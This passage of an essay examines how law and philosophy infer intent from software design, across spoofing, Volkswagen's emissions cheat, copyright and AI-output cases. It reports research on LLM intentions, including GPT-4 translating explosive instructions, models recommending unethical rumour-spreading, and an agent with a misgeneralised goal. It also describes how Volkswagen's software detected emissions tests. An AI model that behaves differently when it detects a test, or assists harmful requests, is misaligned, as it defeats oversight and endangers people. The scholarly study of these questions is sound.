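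Under his definition of direct intent, an agent intends a result x by doing a if it could have acted otherwise, could observe or infer x, foresaw that a could cause x, and aimed at x. The aim may be explicit. Failing that, it is enough that the agent foresaw that some alternative a′ was less likely to cause the result:

P(x | a′) < P(x | a)

P is the agent's own estimate of the probability. Ashton defends this by noting that courts can't observe a defendant's thoughts either. If a man of sound mind aims a loaded gun at somebody's head and fires, we don't need to ask whether he wanted to hurt them.

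The implicit aim rule works for the gun example but is too broad for products. Under it, Martin directly intended the false deadlines, just as Clara did, because he knew that a check would reduce them. A company that could have paid for another month of testing would also directly intend any errors that month would have caught. Ashton recognizes part of the problem when he notes that a self-driving car that always chose the safest act might never leave the garage. But unless the rule limits how much safer or more expensive the alternative may be, it removes the distinction between designed and incidental outcomes.

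Ashton's treatment of oblique intent keeps that difference. In his calculation for the plane, the insurance is worth 100 to the owner, going shopping instead is worth 1, and the deaths are worth some negative number k. Planting the bomb gives 100 + k. If the insurance were certain anyway, shopping would give 101, so the owner intends to collect it. If the deaths were certain anyway, shopping would give only 1 + k, so he doesn't directly intend them. Ashton then counts a side effect x as obliquely intended if either of these holds, where y is the result the agent does intend and C is a threshold between 0 and 1:

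P(x | a) > C  or  P(x | a and y) > C

He leaves C open, and the formula, like the legal tests, doesn't specify whether a refers to one chat or a year of them.

### Double effect as a computer program

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, wrote double effect in a formal logic, so that a program could check whether an act satisfies it. Their four conditions are close to Mangan's: the act is not forbidden (F₁), its benefits exceed its harms by more than a set amount γ (F₂), the agent intends at least one good effect and no bad one (F₃), and no bad effect is a means to a good one (F₄). In symbols:

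DDE ⇔ F₁ ∧ F₂ ∧ F₃ ∧ F₄

For the fourth condition, the program deletes every statement about the people and things involved in the bad effect and checks whether the good effect still follows. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord tried this on two trolley cases in which saving two people would kill one. Switching the trolley to a side track met all four conditions. Pushing a man in front of it failed only the fourth, because the trolley doesn't stop without him.

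Martin's assistant would meet the fourth condition (F₄), since it would still catch fraudsters if the honest customers it misleads didn't exist. Clara's would fail because her savings come from the customers it misleads. Priya's would also fail, although she doesn't intend anyone to be misled, because F₄ concerns what causes the savings rather than what she wants, which F₃ covers. The deletion method is crude because the false deadline and the refund involve the same customer. Deleting her removes both, so almost anything the assistant does to her will look like a means of saving money on her.

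Govindarajulu and Bringsjord also reject the assumption that intentions follow from utilities. They imagine two self-driving cars with the same utility function, each of which hits a dog to avoid hitting a person. One has learned to like killing dogs and intends to do so whenever it can. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner could reply that this liking belongs in the utility function. That would defend their theory but wouldn't help an investigator, who sees the same swerve both times. Like a manager who keeps no records, a completely opaque system would have to report its own intentions and might not be honest, so Govindarajulu and Bringsjord conclude that nobody can check it for double effect.

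### Trying the tests on language models

Ward and colleagues get round this by changing the circumstances and watching what the agent does. They prove that if an agent always adapts in the best possible way, its behaviour reveals the same intentions as its beliefs and preferences would. People can rarely rerun a company's decision, but circumstances can change by chance. Suppose a manufacturer agrees to pay all the refunds on its own brand. If Clara's team then corrects the deadline for that brand and no other, it has changed its behaviour only where the lie no longer saves the company money.

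Decisions made by software are easy to rerun. Ward and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4 a message from a user who feared a heart attack and asked about chewing aspirin. GPT-4 told the user to call for emergency help and not to self-treat. When they added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. By their definition, it had intended the user to get help, because it changed its answer once help was certain. In another conversation, they told GPT-4 to make the user say "banana". It kept giving hints when the user mentioned an apple and stopped when the user mentioned a banana.

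In a third case, the test gave an implausible result. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that it may not have recognised the instructions until it saw the word "C-4", or that the word made it give more weight to avoiding harm. Each case was a single conversation, so the results don't show how often a model behaves this way.

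Ward, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits*, went on to use multiple-choice questions to measure how often models change their answers in response to new information. For example, a user has a headache, the model recommends a painkiller, and the researchers then add that the user has already taken one. The model scores a point if it switches to another helpful answer. GPT-4, Claude Opus and Sonnet, and the largest Llama and Mistral models scored almost perfectly, while the smallest models did worst.

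Another set of questions tested whether models intend unethical means. In one, a user wants a better job, and the model can advise them to talk about their ambitions or to spread rumours about their boss. The test counts a model as intending the rumours if it recommends them when the boss's job is the only suitable one but not otherwise. Guessing would produce that pattern 25% of the time. Claude models and Llama models without chat training showed it about that often, and no model showed it consistently. This doesn't show that the models avoided unethical advice, because two of the Llama chat models typically chose the unethical answer whether or not it was needed, which the test doesn't count as intending it. Another limitation is that GPT-4 wrote the questions that it and the other models answered.

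Later work has made the method look harder to apply. *Compared to What?* (2026) points out that changing one fact in a prompt also changes the words, which mixes the effect of the fact with the effect of the wording, as may have happened with C-4. It proposes checking whether the change has a larger effect than harmless rewording does. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) describes a method for autonomous systems that scores intention and agency separately. If the agency score is too low or the intention score falls in a middle band, the method generates similar scenarios and tries again, and it may still end without a verdict. A method that can end this way seems a better model for courts than a formula that always gives an answer.

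Some systems may lack the beliefs that these definitions require. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) starts from the legal philosopher Antony Duff's definition, under which a person intends a result if they want it, believe that an act might bring it about, and act because of that belief. It considers programs that learn by trial and error which acts earn a reward, without learning to predict what those acts will cause. Such a program could be said to want whatever earns the reward, but the paper concedes that the program's habits may not count as beliefs.

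### The machine's intention and its maker's

Even a reliable test of the machine would not settle what its developer intended. Ward and colleagues discuss a program that learned to play a video game where the player has to collect a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When researchers moved the coin, the program ran past it to the end. The program didn't intend to get the coin, although its developers wanted it to. Another program, trained with coins in many different places, did go after the coin. A system could also learn to pursue a harm that nobody wanted.

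Ashton thinks a machine's intention could still be useful evidence about its owner, who would find it harder to deny knowing what the machine was trying to do. But he also points out a gap in the law. Someone who deliberately uses software to commit a crime is guilty, as with any other tool, but someone who merely helps or encourages another's crime is usually guilty only if the other person commits it, and software can't commit a crime. So even if a test proved that the refund assistant intended to deceive customers, prosecutors could not charge Clara as its accomplice and would have to prove what she intended herself.

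## How do courts read a designer's intent from the design?

To prove what Clara intended, prosecutors have the software, her instructions, and a record of what happened afterwards. They can't look up her payoffs or rerun her decision. American courts often have to infer purpose from this sort of evidence, and one of the leading cases concerns civil service jobs in Massachusetts.

Helen Feeney worked for Massachusetts for twelve years and kept taking exams for better posts. In 1971 she got the second-highest score for a job with the Board of Dental Examiners but was ranked sixth, behind five male veterans. The state ranked every veteran who passed an exam above all non-veterans, and over 98% of its veterans were men. Feeney sued for sex discrimination. A lower court agreed with her that the effect on women was too inevitable to be unintended, and one of its judges compared it to a coin, which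 must have heads down if tails is up.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979) rejected that argument by seven votes to two. The majority accepted that the legislators must have known that most veterans were men. But it held that discriminatory purpose means choosing a rule at least partly "because of," and not merely "in spite of," its effect on a group. This is a stricter test than oblique intent, since knowing that a result is certain isn't enough to satisfy it.

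In a footnote, the majority wrote that such inevitable consequences support a strong inference that they were intended, but called an inference "a working tool, not a synonym for proof." Other evidence outweighed it. Rewarding veterans was a legitimate aim, and the state had been doing it since 1884. The rule also hurt many men, which a rule designed to keep women out would not have needed to do. Of the men the state hired between 1963 and 1973, 46% were not veterans.

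Justice Thurgood Marshall dissented, arguing that when a rule has such a lopsided and foreseeable effect, the state should have to prove that sex played no part in its choice. Milder schemes were available, and about 41 states just added points to veterans' exam scores, usually five or ten. The majority replied that a milder preference would have been no more neutral, because a discriminatory purpose either influenced the choice or didn't. That is true of purpose, but Marshall's point was about evidence, and passing over an easy, less harmful alternative can be evidence of what a person wanted.

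### When a variable stands in for a trait

The constitutional rule in *Feeney* binds governments, so it would apply to a city that bought software to shortlist job applicants. The software might have no data on race but favour people who live near the office, most of whom are white. Distance would then be a proxy, a permitted variable that carries information about a protected trait.

Under *Feeney*, a court first asks whether the variable is a disguise for membership in a group. The majority cited *Guinn v. United States*, a 1915 case about an Oklahoma law that required voters to pass a literacy test but exempted anyone whose ancestors could vote on 1 January 1866. The law didn't mention race, but the date fell before the Constitution protected Black Americans' right to vote, and its only use was to pick out white voters. If the variable has a legitimate use, the court then asks whether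 the people who chose it wanted its effect on the group.

Statistics can help answer the first question. Suppose the city defends its software by pointing out that employees who live nearby stay for four years on average, while others stay for two. If the gap disappears when white employees are compared only with other white employees, and Black employees only with other Black employees, then distance was only a stand-in for race, and the city's explanation fails. If the gap remains within each group, the city has a neutral reason.

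The second question can't be settled from the software. One developer may have suggested distance because the city's lawyers had refused to let him use race, and another because she was trying to reduce staff turnover. They could have written the same line of code. The test also covers a decision to "reaffirm" a rule, so a city that renews the software after seeing its first shortlists makes a new choice, though knowing about their effect would still not be enough. (Federal employment law has a separate rule that can make an employer liable for an unjustified effect without any intent.)

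### Michael Coscia's decoys

The design of a trading program gave the judges in the Seventh Circuit's *USA v. Michael Coscia* (2017) much more evidence of intent. A jury had convicted Coscia, a commodities trader, of fraud and of spoofing, which Congress made a crime in 2010. Spoofing means making a bid or offer with the intent to cancel it before anyone can accept. A trader who wants to buy corn at $3.00 when the price is $3.05 might place huge orders to sell at $3.04, then $3.03 and so on. Other traders think that a lot of corn is coming onto the market, and the price drops. He then buys corn at $3.00 and cancels the huge orders.

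Coscia hired a programmer, Jeremiah Park, to build two programs to do this automatically, and he used them for about ten weeks from August 2011. In one round of trading in copper futures, the program offered five contracts for sale at 32755, a little above the market price. It then placed large orders to buy at 32740, 32745 and 32750. The price rose and the five contracts sold. The program then did the same thing in reverse. It placed an order to buy five contracts at 32750 and large orders to sell a total of 184 contracts at 32770 and then 32765. The price fell, the program bought the five contracts back, and the large orders vanished. All this took about two-thirds of a second and gained Coscia the smallest price step the exchange allowed. The programs repeated it tens of thousands of times and made him $1.4 million.

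The program cancelled a large order when a set time ran out (usually milliseconds), when somebody accepted part of the order, or when the small order on the other side was completely filled. The small orders had no similar protection. When investigators asked Coscia why, he replied, "That's just how it was programmed." At trial he added that cancelling the large orders reduced his risk, which he thought was common sense.

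Park testified that Coscia had asked for a program that would act "like a decoy" and "pump" the market. Park took this to mean that the program should provoke a reaction from other traders' algorithms. The trading figures were consistent with Park's account.

| Measure | Coscia | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Large orders that traded, Chicago Mercantile Exchange | 0.08% | 35.61% of his small orders |
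| Large orders that traded, Intercontinental Exchange | 0.5% | About 52% of his small orders |
| Large orders open for more than a second | 0.57% | 65% for other high-frequency traders |
| Average order as a share of average trade | 1,592% | 91% to 264% for other traders |

He was also responsible for 96% of all cancellations of Brent oil futures on the Intercontinental Exchange over two months.

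Coscia was right that a high cancellation rate doesn't distinguish a criminal from other traders, since high-frequency traders cancel 98% of their orders. But other traders placed orders of roughly one size and cancelled them at one rate, while Coscia placed orders of two sizes and cancelled them at very different rates, in a way that helped the orders he wanted to trade. He also argued that his large orders were real because anyone quick enough could accept them, and some people did. The judges answered that the deception lay in the impression of a moving market, which real orders can create if the trader means to withdraw them. They upheld his conviction and three-year sentence.

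### Orders that are always cancelled

Coscia's lawyers also argued that the spoofing law could catch ordinary traders, since many lawful orders follow automatic conditions. A stop-loss order sells a holding once its price falls to a certain level, and a fill-or-kill order cancels itself unless the whole trade can go through immediately. The judges answered that a person who places one of these orders wants it to be filled if its conditions are met, while a spoofer never does.

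The judges in Coscia's case wrote that lawful orders are cancelled only when some later condition occurs, which is slightly unhelpful because that was also true of Coscia's orders. The difference lies in what his three conditions did together. If nobody responded to a large order, a timer cancelled it. If the market moved as he hoped, the small order traded and the program cancelled the large one. If somebody started to accept the large order, the program withdrew the rest. Every branch led to cancellation, and a large order could trade in full only if somebody was faster than the program. A fill-or-kill order has one branch that ends in the trade its owner asked for.

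In *United States v. Michael Nowak* (2025), also known as *United States v. Smith*, the Seventh Circuit rejected a subtler version of the argument. Gregg Smith and Michael Nowak traded precious metals at JPMorgan, placing their orders by hand. They claimed that they had meant to cancel their large orders only if the small ones went through, and that this conditional intent wasn't enough for spoofing. The court said that waiting until the small order has traded before withdrawing the large one is "the whole point of spoofing," and that intent is measured when a trader places the order.

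Smith's figures were as lopsided as Coscia's. In a set of 100 episodes, 0.18% of his suspect orders traded, against 79.11% of his genuine ones. Former colleagues described his reactions when a large order did trade. One had heard him complain, and another once saw him throw his glasses at the screen. His anger suggests that he had planned for the large orders not to trade, rather than merely expecting it.

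Neither decision discusses a gap in this reasoning. Smith and Nowak clicked a button for each order, but Coscia's programs placed over 450,000 large orders, faster than he could have followed. The judges still asked what he intended "at the time he placed his orders," so they must have treated the intention he had when he commissioned and ran the programs as present in every order. That is reasonable for software whose conditions he chose, as it was for Boonen's fallback price in Singapore.

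### Volkswagen's steering-wheel check

Software's purpose is sometimes clear from what it does, without a programmer's testimony. In 2015 the U.S. Environmental Protection Agency announced that Volkswagen diesel cars contained software that detected emissions tests. During a test, a car runs on rollers through a fixed sequence of speeds, and nobody turns the steering wheel. The software checked the steering position, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. If these matched a test, the pollution controls worked fully. Otherwise the software reduced them, and on the road the cars emitted up to forty times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

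Engineers sometimes have good reasons to reduce pollution controls, such as protecting an engine in very cold weather. Carmakers have used that reason to defend software that cuts back the controls outside a certain temperature range, and European judges have had to decide whether the protection was necessary. Nobody could offer a similar reason for software that cuts back the controls when the driver turns the steering wheel, because turning doesn't create a need to protect the engine.

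Volkswagen pleaded guilty in a U.S. federal court in 2017 and agreed to a criminal penalty of $2.8 billion. It admitted that its engineers realised they couldn't meet the American emissions limits with a diesel car that customers would want, so they wrote software to cheat the test. Later, some cars developed faults, and engineers suspected the cars were staying in test mode on the road. They improved the steering-wheel check so the cars would switch modes more reliably, and hid the purpose of the update. Like Bratman's Terror Bomber, the engineers kept track of the result and corrected it.

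The misleading test result was certainly a means to Volkswagen's end, because the company couldn't have sold the cars without it. The extra pollution could have been a side effect. None of this proves that anybody at Volkswagen wanted dirtier air, and the company would presumably have been happy with a clean engine that was just as cheap and pleasant to drive. An equivalent for the refund assistant would be a rule that gave the correct deadline whenever an enquiry came from the consumer regulator's offices. A prosecutor who found that rule would hardly need Clara's emails to prove an intent to mislead.

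### When the customers do the wrong

Intent is harder to infer when a developer sells a tool that somebody else misuses than when the developer uses its own software, as Coscia and Volkswagen did. In 2018 American prosecutors charged Jitesh Thakkar, a programmer who had built a feature for a trader named Navinder Sarao. The feature moved Sarao's orders to the back of the queue, where they were unlikely to trade. Sarao had already pleaded guilty to spoofing, but prosecutors had to prove that Thakkar shared his purpose. The judge acquitted Thakkar of conspiracy, the jury couldn't agree on the other charges, and prosecutors dropped them.

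Copyright law has the most developed rules on this question. In *Sony v. Universal City Studios* (1984), film studios sued Sony because people used its Betamax video recorders to copy television programmes. The studios had to show only that Sony was responsible for its customers' copying, not that it had made copies itself. The Supreme Court ruled for Sony, five to four. Most owners recorded programmes to watch later, which the majority considered fair use. If a product is capable of substantial lawful uses, a court may not infer that its maker intended infringement merely because it knew some buyers would infringe.

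The reasoning in *Sony* is close to that in *Feeney*. Lawful recording gave Sony a neutral explanation for selling video recorders, just as rewarding veterans gave Massachusetts a neutral explanation for its hiring preference.

*MGM v. Grokster* (2005) shows how a seller can lose that protection. Grokster and another company, StreamCast, gave away file-sharing software, and a statistician working for the studios found that about 90% of the files available on one of the networks were copyrighted. The software also had lawful uses, but all nine justices ruled against the companies because of what they had done to encourage infringement. The companies had tried to attract former users of Napster, a service that had been sued for infringement, and had answered users' questions about playing copyrighted films. Neither had tried to develop a filter, and both earned more from advertising as use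 of the software grew. The justices added that, without the other evidence, the lack of a filter would not have been enough to hold the companies liable.

In March 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* set out how much a seller can know about its customers' infringement without being liable for it. Over about two years, a company working for the music industry sent Cox, an internet provider, 163,148 notices identifying subscribers whose connections it had linked to infringement. Cox kept serving many of those subscribers, and a jury awarded Sony $1 billion. An appeals court threw out the damages but upheld part of the verdict.

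The justices unanimously sided with Cox. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote for seven of them that a provider is liable only if it intends its service to be used for infringement, and that this intent can be shown in only two ways. As Faegre Drinker (2026) summarises the opinion, the provider must either encourage infringement through specific acts or offer a service tailored to it, meaning one with no substantial or commercially significant lawful use. Knowing that customers will infringe is not enough to show intent. Cox had not promoted infringement, and it had responded to the notices with warnings, suspensions and some terminations.

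Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but objected that the majority "unnecessarily limits secondary liability," as the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* reports. She thought earlier cases had left room for ordinary aiding-and-abetting law. According to the American Law Institute's *U.S. Supreme Court Cites Torts 2d and Torts 3d* (2026), she relied partly on section 8A of the Institute's older Restatement of torts, which also counts substantially certain results as intended. Her approach would leave open a claim against a provider that knowingly gave substantial help to a particular infringer, even if the provider had advertised nothing and its service had many lawful uses.

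Her version seems to fit the idea of intention better, because people can show what they want in many ways and the majority allows only two. But the majority's rule is easier for a company to follow, and it keeps general-purpose products on sale. The Congressional Research Service expects the rule to make it harder to win claims against AI companies, as well as internet providers, over their users' infringement. Tyler Ochoa, in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* (Technology & Marketing Law Blog, 2026), predicts that defendants in trademark cases will try to use it too.

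Suppose the company behind the refund assistant sells it to other shops, with a setting that lets each shop display an earlier deadline than the one it applies. A shop could use the setting to cheat customers, but a generous shop could also advertise thirty days and quietly accept claims for thirty-five. If a court applied the copyright rule by analogy, the setting alone wouldn't prove that the company intended to help shops cheat, but a brochure promising to "cut your refund bill" by showing customers the wrong date probably would.

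### Addictive by design

On the day the justices decided *Cox*, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harming a young woman who had started using YouTube at six and Instagram at eleven. According to Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026), her lawyers argued that the companies had deliberately made the platforms addictive and knew they were harming young people. The lawyers showed jurors internal documents in which Mark Zuckerberg and other Meta executives described efforts to attract children and teenagers and keep them on its platforms. The companies answered that their services could not be blamed for complex mental health problems.

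The rule in *Sony* concerns products that customers use to break the law, which Kaley hadn't done. Her lawyers didn't need to prove intent, because the main claim was negligence. Fortune (2026) reports that the jury found each company's negligence was a substantial factor in causing her harm. The jurors split ten to two on the negligence questions, according to the Daily Journal, and awarded her $3 million, with Meta to pay 70% and YouTube the rest.

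The jurors had to consider the companies' state of mind when deciding whether to punish them. CPR News' *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable* (2026) reports that the jurors found "malice, oppression or fraud" and recommended another $3 million, though the judge had the final say on the amount. California's Civil Code defines malice more broadly than the ordinary sense of wanting to hurt someone. It covers both intending to injure the plaintiff and behaving despicably with a wilful and conscious disregard for other people's safety. The second kind is closer to recklessness, so the jury could find malice without deciding that anyone at Meta or YouTube had aimed to make Kaley ill. We can't tell from the finding which kind the jurors had in mind.

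The phrase "addictive by design" covers several different results. The documents are good evidence that Meta aimed to keep young people on its platforms. They are weaker evidence that it aimed to make them unable to stop, although the two aims become harder to separate as a company's target approaches "as many hours as possible". An aim to cause depression is harder still to infer, because a company that sells advertising gains from a teenager's hours on the platform, not from her unhappiness, and would presumably prefer a cheerful user who stayed just as long. On the evidence reported from the trial, the companies seem to have accepted her distress rather than wanted it. Accepting it would not excuse them, and it is enough for the second kind of malice.

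A day earlier, a New Mexico jury had ordered Meta to pay $375 million in a child safety case, according to TheWrap's *Jury Orders Meta and YouTube to Pay $6 Million*. The state had sued under a consumer protection law that allows a penalty for each wilful violation. A company can commit a wilful violation by deliberately misleading the public, even if it doesn't want any child to be harmed.

### What would separate Clara from Martin?

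These cases draw on five main kinds of evidence. An investigator comparing Clara's and Martin's companies, whose assistants are identical, might find the following.

| Evidence | Example from the cases | Clara's company | Martin's company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | Coscia's cancellation conditions | Training that rewards lower refund payments | The same |
| Outcome data | 0.08% of large orders traded | 8% of chats give a false deadline | The same |
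| Instructions to programmers | "Like a decoy" | Advice on wording the deadline so that customers won't check it | Requests to catch more fraud |
| Another explanation | None for Volkswagen's steering-wheel check | Fraud control, which nobody there measures | Fraud control, with weekly reports |
| Response to warnings | Volkswagen's update | Restores the false deadline when an update removes it | Leaves the deadline corrected |

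The parameters and outcome data supported Coscia's conviction only when combined with a comparison, and the investigator can make one here too. Honest mistakes about a deadline should sometimes give customers too much time. If each error were equally likely to lengthen or shorten the period, the chance that twenty in a row would all shorten it would be about one in a million. So the errors have a cause that favours the shop. This helps distinguish version B from version C, but not Clara from Martin, because training pushed both of their assistants in the same direction.

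Instructions are more revealing, but people learn to be careful about what they write. One of Nowak's colleagues testified that Nowak had coached him before a compliance review: "Remember, every order we placed, we intended to trade." People can also invent an innocent explanation afterwards, so it matters whether Martin was measuring fraud before anybody complained.

What a company does after a warning is harder to fake, because by then it knows about the harm and its choice costs money. Volkswagen's engineers showed their intent by repairing the cheat. Doing very little is more ambiguous. Cox cut off 32 subscribers for infringement in two years and more than 600,000 for not paying their bills, which suggests that it cared much more about the bills but doesn't show that it wanted its customers to pirate music. Martin might read the complaints and leave the false deadline in place because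 the check costs $50,000. Clara might do the same because she likes the savings, and their conduct will look the same until an update removes the false deadline.

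## Who has acted when the machine carries out a user's request?

The refund assistant gives its false deadline only after a customer asks about her refund, but the company's software supplies the answer, so she has not misled herself. Who acted is less clear when a user asks for the thing that turns out to be unlawful, such as a picture of a famous character, the text of a newspaper article, or a purchase from a site that bans AI agents. The developer can then argue that it only made a tool and that the user did the rest.

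Courts must decide who acted before they can ask what anyone intended, and the answer often determines whether intent matters. Under US copyright law, someone who makes an infringing copy is liable even if they didn't know the work was protected. Someone who only provides the means is harder to hold liable, and since *Cox v Sony* a service provider must have intended the infringement to be liable for it. A company whose machine made the copy therefore has a good reason to argue that its customer made it.

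### Who presses the button?

American judges developed a test for this after a critic of Scientology posted parts of its founder's writings to an online discussion group. The copyright owner sued Netcom, an internet provider whose computers had automatically stored the messages and passed them on. If that made Netcom a copier, every other provider that carried the group was one too. In *Religious Technology Center v. Netcom* (1995), the judge compared Netcom to the owner of a copying machine who lets the public use it. He wrote that copyright infringement needs no guilty mind, but that there should still be "some element of volition or causation." According to the National Law Review, later cases about automated systems have focused on that element rather than on whether anyone copied consciously.

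Lawyers call this requirement volitional conduct, a misleading name because volition ordinarily means willing something. Meyer (2025) argues that courts are really asking about proximate cause, which the drunken killer's whisky probably was not. *A Deep Look at Copyright's Volitional Conduct Doctrine and Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Goranin, 2025) also treats the doctrine as one about causation. On this view, a court can find that a company made a copy without finding that anybody there wanted it.

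The leading case is *The Cartoon Network LP, LLLP v. CSC Holdings, Inc.* (2008), decided by the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court in New York. The cable company Cablevision planned a new service that would let customers record television programmes on its computers instead of on a box at home. When a customer chose a programme and pressed record, the system would save a separate copy for that customer. Television networks and film studios sued, claiming that Cablevision itself would be making the copies.

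The judges disagreed, comparing Cablevision to a shop owner who charges people to use a photocopier on the premises rather than to a service that makes copies at a customer's request, as Gibbons Law Alert's *Copy Machine or Copy Service?* explains. They thought it mattered that an employee who receives a request then chooses to operate the machine, whereas an automatic system just carries out the request.

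Oddly, this means that Cablevision would have been the copier if it had hired people to take requests by telephone and press record. Because it used software instead, its customers were the copiers, although they wanted the same thing and got the same recordings. A company can apparently make its customers the ones who act by removing its own staff from the process.

The judges set some limits. They pointed out that Cablevision chose which channels to carry but not what those channels showed, and they left open whether a company might contribute so much to a copy that it should count as a copier too. In 2009 another New York court found Usenet.com directly liable for music that its subscribers had chosen to download. Usenet.com had set up servers specially for music files and kept those files longer than other files.

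The Second Circuit later returned to a narrower test, asking in *ABKCO v. Sagan* (2022) who had actually pressed the button. Meyer thinks this is a dangerous oversimplification. Taken literally, the test would mean that an executive who orders an employee to copy a film has not copied it.

### Who brought the original?

The photocopier comparison depends on something that Justice Antonin Scalia brought out in 2014, in his dissent in *ABC v. Aereo*, a case about streaming broadcast television. A copy shop's customers decide what to copy. A video-on-demand service also responds automatically to its customers, but it has chosen the films they can pick from. (The majority found Aereo liable because it worked so much like a cable company.)

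Generative AI doesn't fit either description neatly. In *Who Is Responsible for AI Copyright Infringement?*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, the legal scholar Michael Goodyear imagines a student, Shane, who asks Anthropic's chatbot Claude for love song lyrics and unknowingly gets some close to Taylor Swift's "Love Story". Shane chose the subject, and the developer chose the training text and probably tried to prevent such copying, but nobody chose to reproduce Swift's words.

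Perplexity, an AI company whose "answer engine" searches the web and writes replies to questions, has used the volitional-conduct defense in several lawsuits. After the New York Times and the Chicago Tribune sued it in December 2025, it argued that any infringing answers resulted from users' queries and not from "any volitional conduct by Perplexity," according to Bloomberg Law's *Perplexity AI Seeks to Trim NYT, Chicago Tribune Copyright Suits* (2026). It added that the queries in the newspapers' complaints were highly unusual and had been written for the lawsuit. It had already made a similar argument against Encyclopaedia Britannica, and it repeated the argument against CNN, according to Law360's *AI Co. Perplexity Moves To Trim CNN Infringement Suit*.

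The lawyer Garhart (2026), in *Is Perplexity's 'no volition' copyright strategy a clever legal shield*, thinks the "no volition" argument will probably fail at an early stage and that its later prospects are uncertain. Unlike a photocopier customer, who brings the page to be copied, Perplexity's user brings only a question. Before the user asks it, the company's system may already have copied a newspaper's article from its website and stored it in an index. The system then loads the text into memory and writes an answer from it. All of this copying follows from how the company designed the system. Perplexity can reply that it takes in large parts of the web and never picked out a particular article. Garhart answers that the volition doctrine has never required an intent to infringe, only conduct that caused the copy.

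Both sides are partly right, and a lot depends on what the user typed. Suppose a reader asks what happened in parliament yesterday and gets four paragraphs of a paywalled article. She chose the subject, but the company's system chose the article and the words. A second reader names the article and asks for its full text. He chose the work, though the company still supplied the text. A third pastes in the first half and keeps asking for the next sentence until he has the rest. Perplexity may have queries like the third reader's in mind, and its defence is reasonable against a claim based on the answers to them, but it is very weak against a claim based on the answer the first reader got.

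American judges have so far let claims over AI outputs proceed without deciding who has acted. Syracuse Law Review's *OpenAI Gets Denied Dismissal in Copyright Infringement Claim* reports that in October 2025 Judge Sidney Stein refused to dismiss authors' claims over ChatGPT because a reasonable jury could find some of its outputs substantially similar to their books. Stein also let other claims over outputs continue that December, according to Barry Sookman's *Ziff Davis v OpenAI* (2025). Rulings at this stage decide only whether a claim can go forward.

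Perplexity has also relied on *Cox* against the claim that it helped its users infringe, according to MLex's *Perplexity AI moves to dismiss LLM output claims* (2026). If both arguments succeeded, the company would not be the copier, and knowing about the copying would not make it an accomplice. The newspapers would then have to pursue readers one at a time. Copyhype's *Pressing the Reset Button on Volitional Conduct* (2026) reports that, for this reason, a growing number of lawyers want courts to reconsider direct liability.

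Goodyear proposes avoiding the problem by treating the AI system as a legal person and calling it the infringer. Developers would then be liable only for their own part, for instance if they learned of a particular infringement and did nothing to stop it from happening again. This would spare a careful developer from liability for copies it couldn't have predicted, and it would spare Shane too. But the developer's earlier choices, such as what to train on and whether to filter outputs, would matter only as contributions to the machine's act, even though those choices make up most of the complaint in Perplexity's case.

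### Ultraman and nine German songs

Courts outside the United States have been more willing to find that the developer acted. GEMA, a society that collects royalties for German songwriters, sued OpenAI because ChatGPT reproduced the lyrics of nine well-known songs in response to simple prompts. OpenAI argued that the person who typed the prompt had produced the text. The Munich Regional Court rejected this argument in November 2025 because the prompts had left the content to the model, while OpenAI had selected the lyrics as training data, designed the model and operated it.

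The court also held that the model contained copies of the lyrics, since they could be extracted so easily. That copying was complete before any user made a request. Conventus Law (2026) reports that the same court ruled against the American music generator Suno in July 2026, prohibiting it from copying songs for training, storing them in the model, offering the model to the public, and reproducing the songs in outputs. At most, a developer could defend the last of these by arguing that only the user acts.

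*China GenAI Litigation Update* (Ran, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes two Chinese cases about pictures of Ultraman, a Japanese superhero, in which the courts reached different conclusions. In the Guangzhou case, users of a website typed prompts about Ultraman and got images very similar to the protected character. The court found that the website's operator had infringed, without considering what the operator knew or could control, or what part the user had played. It considered fault only when it set the damages.

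In the Hangzhou case, users had uploaded pictures of Ultraman and used them to train LoRA models, small add-ons that teach an image generator a particular character or style. The court reasoned that the platform had not infringed directly, because the users had determined the content and the platform had neither uploaded the pictures nor published the results. But it held the platform liable for contributing to the infringement, because the platform had not taken reasonable care. The court considered, among other things, how famous the character was, how obvious the infringement was, how the platform made its money and whether it had taken reasonable precautions.

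The outcomes of the two cases conflict less than their reasoning does. In Hangzhou the users supplied the original work, like customers at a photocopier, whereas in Guangzhou they supplied only a name. The GEMA case resembles Guangzhou because users did not supply the nine songs. Courts could reach all three results by asking who supplied the work, without having to decide who pressed a button.

Goranin considers how precautions should count. A filter shows that a company tried to prevent copying, but also that it can control the output. The judge in the Usenet.com case treated the company's filtering of some material as a sign of control, and partly for that reason counted the company as a copier. The Hangzhou court would have counted reasonable precautions in the platform's favour. The Hangzhou approach seems better, because treating developers as the actor for having a filter would discourage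 them from using one.

### Patents on a method

A patent can cover a method, meaning a series of steps, and a company infringes it by carrying out those steps. As with copyright, direct infringement does not require intent. A maker whose devices carry out the steps when customers use them may therefore argue, like Cablevision, that its customers are the ones who acted.

SiRF Technology made chips and software for satellite navigation devices, and its own computers predicted the satellites' positions. In *SiRF Technology v. International Trade Commission* (2010), it argued that its customers had performed some of the patented steps by forwarding the predictions and switching on the devices. The Federal Circuit, the appeals court for US patent cases, held that SiRF had performed those steps. Once switched on, a device followed SiRF's program automatically, without further action by the user.

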